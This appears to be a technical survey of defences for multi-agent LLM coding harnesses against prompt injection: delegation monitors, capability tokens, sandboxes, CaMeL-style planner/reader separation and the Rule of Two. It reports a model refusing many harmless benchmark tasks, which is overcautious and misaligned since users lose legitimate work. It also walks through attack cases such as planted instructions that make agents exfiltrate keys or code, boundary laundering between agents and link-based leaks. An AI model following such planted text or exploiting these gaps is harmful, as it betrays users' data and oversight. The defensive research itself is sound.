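Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built and tested a monitor that enforces attenuation. Each grant names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, the operations it may perform and where the data may go. A child's grant can't be broader than its parent's in any of these respects and must allow fewer further levels of delegation. Unlike an entry in the registry, a grant can be revoked, and revoking it also revokes every grant derived from it. A subagent that resumes after the user has cancelled the task therefore can't act.

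The main test used five office workflows, such as summarising a confidential contract, with instructions planted in documents, shared memory or messages between agents. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is easy to mislead. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless runs.

All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review, where the legitimate destination was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. The monitor checks the sender, the kind of data and the destination, but not the content. If it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit an otherwise identical comment that contains a secret. The documentation subagent would have the same problem if the approved documentation site published its visitors' search terms.

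In a related test with scripted agents, a plain list of allowed destinations did as well against leaks as DelegateGuard. In ten other cases, a worker carried on after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the list blocked none.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and requires a separate signed token for each tool call. Each token covers one action on one resource and has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money allows one payment within 30 seconds. An agent can pass a token to a subagent, but it can't change the action or resource, or increase the lifetime or number of calls.

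They tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which agents do ordinary tasks while reading planted instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, unprotected | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
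| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Most of the tool-based attacks that still succeeded did so because the policy had left an argument or a source of text unprotected.

These results are encouraging, but a developer should expect worse ones. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the benchmarks' tools and user tasks, whereas a developer must write them before knowing what people will ask. They also didn't test attacks adapted to the defence. Part of the benefit comes from checking where an argument, such as a payee's name, originated, which controls information flow rather than narrowing rights. They tested delegation only in small scenarios, where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen or reuse a delegated right.

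Speed isn't an obstacle. AgentCap's checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model.

### Mandatory access control

In mandatory access control, the system sets rules that its users and programs can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents in a framework called SEAgent. The paper defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Nobody can list that minimum in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules.

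In SEAgent, each tool has labels for where it acts, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. Agents and databases also have labels for trustworthiness. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which user, agent or tool has passed information to which. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to it against a set of rules, then denies the action, allows it or asks the user. One rule denies any use of a sensitive tool if an untrusted agent appears earlier on the path, even when a trusted agent makes the call.

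Ji and colleagues cover five routes to escalation:

- a malicious user's request
- text returned by a tool
- a poisoned database
- an instruction from one agent to another, which creates a confused deputy
- an untrusted agent from a third party

SEAgent handles the first by keeping users' sessions apart and the others with four rules. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded against SEAgent.

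There is much less evidence for the two routes that involve several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and used one case, in which a malicious browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request. This shows that the rule works as designed, but not how it would perform across many multi-agent systems.

Task success was mixed. The table shows the share of correct tool calls on API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tasks, with SEAgent's memory component switched off.

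| Tools needed | Unprotected | SEAgent | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

With the memory component on, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent, and a task with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. Most of the delay came from the extra model calls that manage memory. In another test, each rule check took less than six milliseconds.

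Ji and colleagues measured security and usefulness on different benchmarks, so their results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks could still be completed under the rules that blocked every attack. In the test with several agents, SEAgent matched or exceeded the unprotected system's overall success rate. But the researchers skipped the labels and rule enforcement in that test because the tools were simulated, so the result can't show how enforcement affects usefulness when agents work together.

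The running example suggests that SEAgent could seriously interfere with legitimate work. One of its rules denies moderately or highly sensitive writes when untrusted outside text appears earlier on the path. In the example, the documentation subagent reads a web page, and the main agent uses its report to edit the code. If the developer labels web pages as untrusted and editing as moderately sensitive, SEAgent blocks the edit, which was the purpose of the task. Both false alarms in the API-Bank test were of this kind, with an agent consulting Wikipedia before it recorded health data or booked an appointment. Labelling the source as trusted removes the alarm, but it also lets through an attacker who has altered a page there.

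SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require denying such actions, though that would mean writing many more rules.

### Why a shell defeats a short tool list

A list of permitted tools is the simplest way to reduce the privileges a subagent inherits, and several harnesses already offer one. It works well when each tool does one thing, but permitting a shell lets the subagent start almost any program on the machine, including editors, network clients and programming language interpreters.

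*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that a developer might want to control, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and reports which ones each harness makes possible. OpenCode's plan mode blocks the editing tool but keeps the shell, and it allows the same 537 outcomes as OpenCode's ordinary coding mode. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the shell, and the number falls from 552 to 76. These counts treat every outcome as equally important and don't measure how likely an attack is, but the contrast is too large to depend on either limitation.

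A subagent's job title was no better a guide to what it could do. OpenCode's Explore subagent, meant for studying code, could bring about all 537 outcomes. In Codex, each subagent had the same authority as the main agent, so starting more subagents created more agents that could act without another's agreement.

Anthropic also treats broad shell access as a special case. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a session that enters auto mode drops standing approvals for the whole shell, because those approvals would let the most dangerous commands run without the classifier checking them.

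If a subagent needs a shell for one narrow purpose, a hook can inspect each command. In Anthropic's example, a subagent queries a database, and a script rejects commands containing words such as "delete" or "update". The script checks only for database keywords, so it doesn't restrict other shell commands. Chen and colleagues found that checking a command's wording was less reliable than limiting what the command could reach.

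### Sandboxes for files and the network

A sandbox enforces limits on a subagent outside the model and the tool list. A file sandbox restricts which folders a program can read or change, and a network sandbox restricts which servers it can contact. Both apply to any program the shell starts, including scripts that never make a tool call.

*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, teaching material from UT Austin, compares four controls against one attack. A developer asks an agent to review a proposed code change, and the change contains a comment with instructions to upload the developer's private login key. A saved checkpoint doesn't help, because restoring files can't undo the upload. A permission prompt displays the upload, which helps if the developer reads it. A file sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, which is outside the project. A network sandbox stops the upload to an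 unapproved server.

The two sandboxes protect against different losses. A subagent that has to read the project's source code can't be kept away from it, so only the network sandbox prevents theft of that code. But the network sandbox doesn't stop a subagent from deleting files or adding a back door. Claude Code's separate working copies provide some protection against this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks a subagent's commands if it detects that they would reach the main copy. The developer can then throw away a damaged copy, but a back door still reaches the main copy if nobody notices it before merging.

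To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The documentation subagent has all three, since it reads private code, opens strangers' web pages and sends web requests. A developer could remove one by letting the subagent fetch pages but not read the repository. The parent would then have to describe the relevant code in its question, and an attacker could steal only what the question contained. But *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that limiting what a subagent can obtain doesn't limit what its parent tells it.

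### Credentials that can only be narrowed

Tool limits and sandboxes protect less if the subagent holds a credential with the developer's full rights. Giving each subagent a separate credential, valid for a short time and a few operations, limits what an attacker can do after stealing it. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later. Tokens that expired within an hour would have stopped working by then, although an attacker who acted immediately could still have used them.

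Somebody has to create these narrower credentials, and asking the service for a new one each time can be slow. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the service. The service starts with a secret key k and computes a signature for the token's identifier. Each added condition cᵢ produces a new signature from the previous one:

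$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a function that combines a key with a message and is impractical to reverse. A parent could add the conditions "read only" and "expires in ten minutes", then give the subagent the token with only the last signature. The subagent can add more conditions for a helper, but it can't remove one, because that would require an earlier signature, which it doesn't have. When the token comes back, the service recomputes the chain of signatures from k and checks every condition.

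OAuth, the standard that many services use to let an application act for a user, has an extension called token exchange. A program presents one token to an authorisation server and receives another, which can have a narrower scope and name the subagent as the acting party. Each step requires a request to the server, but the server can refuse the request and keep a record. The standard doesn't require the new token to have a narrower scope, so the server's own policy has to enforce that.

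*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation can't increase authority, provided the software meets certain conditions. The credential has to specify the actual rights, not just the name of a scope, and the software that checks the credential has to be able to interpret those rights. If a service offers a single scope for reading and writing, nobody can limit a token to reading. The cryptography is already fast enough. The paper cites tests of 5,400 generated delegation chains in which each link took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify.

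Revoking a grant is harder if the subagent works offline or in a queue, because the revocation may reach it late. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants for high-risk actions, with a check against the issuer each time the subagent uses one.

### Theft, damage and delay

Limits on depth, number and turns mostly slow an attack, because a subagent needs only one request to send out a key and one command to push bad code. Claude Code lets an author set a maximum number of turns, but when a subagent reaches it, the parent receives a partial result and can resume the subagent. These limits still help against runaway costs and attacks that need many attempts. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refused or suspicious action. With its default settings, three such actions in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.27, and AgentCap then withdraws all of the agent's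 rights.

The table shows what each control can do once a subagent obeys an attacker, assuming that someone has configured the control correctly.

| Control | Theft | Damage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tool list without shell, editing or outside services | Doesn't stop it if the subagent can read secrets and fetch pages | Stops direct changes |
| File sandbox | Protects secrets outside the permitted folders | Protects files outside the permitted folders |
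| Network sandbox | Stops transfers to unapproved servers | Stops changes to unapproved outside services |
| Separate working copy | Doesn't stop it | Makes changes to the repository easy to discard |
| Narrow, short-lived credential | Limits which data a thief can reach and for how long | Limits which changes a thief can make and for how long |
| Limits on depth, number and turns | Slow it | Slow it |
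| Human approval | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices |

None of these controls prevents a false report from misleading the parent. But they also apply to the parent, so a parent with narrow rights does less harm when it acts on a false report.

### Human approval

A person who reads every permission request carefully can catch misuse that no fixed rule describes. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and connects this with approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

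The 93% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests people approve. Most requests are harmless, and if one in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But a person who almost always clicks "approve" has little reason to study the next prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some may be supervising it differently. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), researchers have done little to study how developers judge individual requests from coding agents.

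Subagents make the reviewer's job harder because several can send requests at once, each from a conversation that the user hasn't been following. An attacker may also get more than one attempt. If a user misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of five such requests is about 41%.

Approval prompts also cover only some actions. Chen and colleagues found that the main agent could bring about 53% of their 599 outcomes on its own in the Codex mode that asks for approval. Switching to full access raised this to 100%.

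Adding approval prompts therefore gives limited protection and may weaken the prompts that matter. UT Austin recommends deciding in advance which actions must never become routine. Edits in a disposable copy can run without approval, because the developer can undo them. Pushing code, deploying it or sending data to a new server should always need approval. In the running example, the documentation subagent would never prompt the user, and the main agent would ask before each push.

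A classifier can make the routine decisions without fatigue. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using it instead of skipping permission checks, but not instead of careful human review of important systems.

### The cost of strict limits

Rules that are too narrow block legitimate work. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a language model writes the rules for each task. The two had similar attack success rates on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but when there was no attack, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks and AgentCap completed 78.4%. Progent's rules often allowed only the arguments that the model had predicted from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other arguments.

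Rules can also conflict, so AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. The researchers' own customer-service policy had only eight capabilities, but the program found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record under it, because one rule required something that another prohibited.

Rules that are too broad tend to go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. Tran-Truong and colleagues varied the initial grant but kept the monitor the same. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked every legitimate transfer, which a user would notice at once. Adding one outside destination for convenience blocked nothing, but it let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. An organisation that fixes its rules only when someone complains will therefore tend to make them broader over time.

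Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic describes them as safe, but says that someone has to configure each new capability and that any task that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

Some jobs, such as repairing a failed build, have needs that are hard to list in advance. For these jobs, running the subagent on a disposable machine that has no company keys and can reach only a short list of servers is more practical than writing a precise list of tools. The developer can review the finished change before it leaves the machine.

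## Which designs stop untrusted text from directing a subagent?

Permission limits can't take away rights the task needs, so an attacker who directs the documentation subagent can still steal source code. Information-flow controls instead limit what text can affect, so a subagent can use an answer from a web page without the page determining which tool runs next.

### Keeping the origin of a text

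Delegation raises the standing of a stranger's words because the harness drops their origin when it builds the subagent's prompt. The direct repair is to keep the origin label. The harness also needs a rule for text that draws on several sources, and the cautious rule is that such text ranks no higher than its least trusted source. If L(s) is the instruction level of source s, and a text d draws on the set of sources S, then

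$$L(d) = \min_{s \in S} L(s), \quad \text{where tool} < \text{user} < \text{system}.$$

In the running example, the developer might ask the main agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on the project's public page. The main agent reads the report and asks the documentation subagent how the library handles logins. It includes in its request the address of a guide that the stranger recommended in the report.

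| Part of the delegation message | Source | Level |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Find out how the library handles logins | Developer's request | User |
| Use the guide at this address | Stranger's bug report | Tool |
| Whole message, under the cautious rule | Both | Tool |

If the harness gives the whole message a single label, the subagent should ignore all of it, including the developer's question. Labelling each part separately lets the subagent answer the question and treat the address as a suggestion to check.

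But the parent is a language model and doesn't assemble its message from labelled parts. It may paraphrase the bug report and combine it with the developer's request in one sentence. Security tools for ordinary programs use taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows the mark as the program copies the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over to agents because a paraphrase can keep a text's meaning without copying its data. The bug report can also influence the parent without contributing any words to the message, for instance by causing it to delegate. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the marks disappear once a value enters the model's conversation.

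The harness could assume that everything in the parent's context influenced everything it wrote. This would be safe, but after the main agent had read one web page, every later task it delegated would rank at the tool level. Other systems try to reconstruct which content influenced which output. NeuroTaint, the tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, does this after a run ends, which helps an investigation but doesn't prevent the harm. *SafeFlow* (2026) builds a graph of messages and tool calls while the agents work and applies fixed rules to it. Language models supply part of that graph, so their mistakes can affect the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that each delegation may compress, transform or lose the context, so influence gets harder to trace as the chain of subagents grows.

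### Separating the planner from the reader

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planner never reads untrusted text, so it can't mix that text into a task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a privileged model (the planner) that receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, and a quarantined model (the reader) that processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software runs the tools and stores the reader's answers under variable names. The planner can output the instruction "send the message to the address in variable 1" without ever seeing the address.

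The documentation subagent doesn't fit this pattern, because the model that reads web pages can also open files and request more pages. To fit, ordinary software would have to fetch the page and give it to a model that can only return text. Instructions planted in the page could still distort its answer, but they couldn't make the model open a source file or send its contents anywhere.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' general principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so their six patterns give up some of an agent's flexibility.

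One of the six designs, map-reduce, suits a parent with many subagents. For example, an assistant must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. It starts a separate subagent to read each file and answer only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files or change the recipient.

### Fixed-format reports

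A planner that never sees an answer can't adapt to it, which seriously handicaps an agent that writes code. One compromise is to show the planner the reader's report only in a fixed format that leaves little room for instructions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that reads online documentation. A quarantined model converts each page into a formal description of the library's functions, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a function name. The coding agent receives only that description. The researchers consider this the safest of the designs they examined for such an agent, though it loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

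The report format has to restrict content as well as length. A field for a package name stops an attacker from writing a paragraph of orders, but a malicious package can have a short, well-formed name. In the earlier example of a misleading report, the attacker needed only that one field. To guard against this, the harness could accept only packages on a list the developer has approved. A yes-or-no field limits the attacker to two possible reports, but a wrong "yes" can still do harm if the parent relies on it.

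Ordinary code has to enforce the format, because an attacker who controls the subagent can make it ignore a formatting instruction.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the planner-and-reader idea into a full system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL's planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python before it receives any untrusted data. The program specifies which tools to call, in what order and with which values. A special interpreter then runs it and calls a quarantined model whenever the program needs information from untrusted text.

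*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains why the separation isn't enough by itself. In one example, the plan reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends that address a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but may be able to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. If so, the plan runs as written and sends the message to the attacker.

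CaMeL labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy (a short Python function) checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could block a message if the recipient's address came from an untrusted source. The labels work here because the interpreter, rather than a model, combines the values.

A CaMeL policy applies to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole plan before any tool runs, which allows rules about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path so that the planner can repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe plans.

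The first version of the CaMeL paper reported solving 67% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security. The revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. These runs used different set-ups, so they don't give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion, but they show that the reduction depends heavily on the implementation and the model.

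*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports reruns in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 with policies off. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. The paper's own system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

Two more attacks in those reruns showed a limit of fixed plans. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so the fixed plan allowed almost anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that one of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was similar, with a document directing a payment, and that CaMeL's developers place that case outside their threat model. The same problem arises when a developer asks an agent to follow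 a project's setup notes.

Fixed plans also work badly for coding, because the next step often depends on what the last command printed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured how much plans grow in a less predictable setting. They averaged about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo, compared with 41 tool calls and 40 branches for operating a computer in the paper's main system.

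### CaMeL agents that call other agents

A group of agents can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

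The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans because their planners never saw the planted text. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is the same relabelling that He and colleagues found in coding harnesses, but here it defeated a system built to keep instructions and data apart.

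Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this problem exists in any tree of two or more such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can use one tool's result to word a request to another agent. In every such tree, some user request will let the untrusted data change an agent's plan. This doesn't make every request exploitable, but securing each agent separately can't guarantee the security of the group.

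Multi-CaMeL splits each delegation into a message that the subagent's planner reads and a set of variables whose values the planner can use but not see. The interpreter rejects the call if the message depends on any tool's output. Values keep their labels when they pass between agents, so one policy can cover the whole tree of agents.

In the bug-report example, the main agent would ask the subagent how the library handles logins and tell it that a variable holds the address of a suggested guide. The subagent's planner could have that page fetched without reading anything the stranger wrote. The subagent's report would return to the main agent as another labelled value, so an order in the report couldn't reach the main agent's planner. A false package name could still pass through as data unless a policy stopped the agent from installing packages named on web pages.

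To test this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo by splitting its tools among two to four subagents under a coordinator. Each figure in the table comes from 949 tests run with no policies configured.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
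| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Separate CaMeL agents already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so multi-CaMeL could do only slightly better on this benchmark. But every attack that succeeded against the separate agents used boundary laundering, and an attacker who knew the design could use it deliberately.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both designs on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find the requested records and returned similar ones, which the parent's program then used.

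Under this guarantee, untrusted data can still determine which of the planner's branches runs. CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, and multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. The proof covers only trees in which each subagent has one parent, so it doesn't extend to agents that share memory or message each other directly.

Neither CaMeL nor multi-CaMeL protects against a malicious plugin that supplies the subagent's definition. CaMeL treats system prompts as trusted, and multi-CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted too, so the attacker's text goes straight to the planner. The developer has to rely on permission limits that the plugin can't change.

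### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who can't rebuild their harness around an interpreter can use simpler rules about which abilities to combine. One is to avoid giving an agent all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that outside communication is hard to contain, because even loading an image or showing a link that the user clicks can send data out.

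Willison advises removing one of the three instead of relying on a filter. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to damage. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
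- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally

An agent may have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The documentation subagent has all three. Removing its access to the repository would leave it with A and C, and letting it read only documentation that the company has checked would leave it with B and C.

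Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it can research on the open internet first, then switch off outside communication before it opens internal systems. The agent may have read malicious text by the time it reaches the private data, so it must have no way to send that data out.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. The rule doesn't prevent false information in an agent's answer, and a person may approve a harmful action without reading it. An agent that satisfies the rule can also have more privileges than it needs, so Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

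### Applying the rules to the whole tree

Both rules can fail if a developer applies them to each agent separately. For example, a company's coordinating agent might have three subagents. One reads bug reports from the public, one searches the customer database, and one posts on the company's forum.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Can send or change things |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bug-report reader | Yes | No | No |
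| Database searcher | No | Yes | No |
| Forum poster | No | No | Yes |
| All three, through the coordinator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each subagent has only one of the three properties, but a planted bug report could claim that a public reply must include certain customers' details. If the subagent that reads the report repeats this claim, the coordinator may ask the second subagent for the details and give them to the third to post.

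Meta's definition of a session makes this mistake easy, because it treats a fresh context window as a new session. An ordinary subagent has a fresh context window, so a developer might apply the rule to it afresh. But the delegation message and the report carry text across the boundary. If F(i) is the set of properties that agent i has, and G is a group of agents that can pass text to each other, the safe version of the rule is

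$$\left|\bigcup_{i \in G} F(i)\right| \leq 2.$$

Most coding agents would fail this test, since the group usually has to read outside material, work on private code and change files. Provenance labels allow a less drastic rule: the harness could block only messages that contained private data or were derived from untrusted text, and the forum poster could keep working. Fixed formats also help, because a bug-report reader that can return only a category and a severity has little way to ask for customers' details.

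Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a 2025 demonstration on Google's coding tool Antigravity. Researchers at PromptArmor planted instructions in a web page that offered an integration guide. The main agent collected code and cloud credentials, then used a browser subagent to send them to an outside site. The subagent didn't need its own access to the credentials because the main agent supplied them. Antigravity restricted the browser to a list of permitted sites, but the default list included a service where anyone can record incoming requests.

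Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three abilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outbound requests, though injected text can still affect the answers. Anthropic let Claude's chat product open only addresses that came from the user, a search result or a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had used links in fetched pages to extract personal details, which was possible because the choice of link can carry information. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links. In a tree of agents, a restriction on outside communication has to cover every agent that can make a request.

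### Selecting and revoking memory

A subagent that copies its parent's conversation may receive planted text without anyone delegating it. Cai and colleagues propose two controls for this. The first divides the parent's memory into segments, each with a sensitivity label such as public, task-local or privileged. A new subagent gets only the segments that its role is cleared to see. If m(a) is the parent's memory, ℓ(g) is the label of segment g, and ρ(b) is the clearance of the subagent's role, then the subagent's memory is

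$$m(b) = \{\, g \in m(a) : \ell(g) \leq \rho(b) \,\}.$$

In the demonstration with the joke-telling subagent, the planted rule would have a task-local label that the subagent's role didn't cover, so the subagent would never receive the rule.

This depends on somebody labelling each segment correctly when it enters the memory, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. Even correct labels may not be enough, because sensitivity differs from trustworthiness. Text from a public web page isn't secret, so the harness could reasonably label it public and pass it to every subagent, along with any instructions planted in it. Information-flow systems often keep a separate label for each. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites Fides, which tracks both confidentiality and integrity (whether a source can be trusted). Memory selection needs the integrity label to stop injected text.

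The second control is the shared log of changes. Before a subagent acts on something it inherited, it checks the log to see whether that item has since been revoked. If the user removes a malicious page from the main agent's conversation, subagents that copied the page earlier would stop using it.

Somebody has to notice the page before it can be revoked. A subagent may also have paraphrased the page in its own notes, and revoking the page wouldn't affect those notes unless the harness had recorded their source. The check is weak if the model performs it, since a model that already follows an attacker may skip it. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version for shared files, in which the harness rejects any change based on outdated information. They explain how both controls would have stopped the attacks they demonstrated, but they didn't measure either one.

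Revoking a segment of memory doesn't withdraw the permissions a subagent received, so a harness needs to be able to revoke both. The design by Tran-Truong and colleagues already cancels every permission derived from a revoked one. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes linking security warnings in either the parent agent or the subagent to the work they affect, so that a problem in the subagent can also restrict what the parent does with the result.

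### Training models to resist injection

Training lowers the chance that a model obeys planted text. Unlike these designs, it doesn't require a fixed plan or a restricted report, so it reduces flexibility far less. The best current models do well on standard tests. In experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5% of them. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it recognised the benchmark as a security test, so the refusals may not reflect its normal behaviour.

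In August 2026, Willison reported that a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks in 720 attempts on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, so the result reflects the protection from that mode's classifier as well as the models' training. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts on the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

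Attack success rates also vary with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

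A model may also resist the attacks in one benchmark better than those in another. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading too much into GPT-5.5's perfect score, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

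Models learn in training to distrust text that carries a tool label, but delegating to a subagent removes that label. Better tracking of where text came from would therefore make existing training more effective, even if the labels were imperfect.

Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions call for a malicious package that looks like an ordinary helper. The instructions need not look like an injection. A policy of refusing to install packages named by an untrusted source would stop the attack even if it went undetected, but it would also block legitimate packages until the developer approved them.
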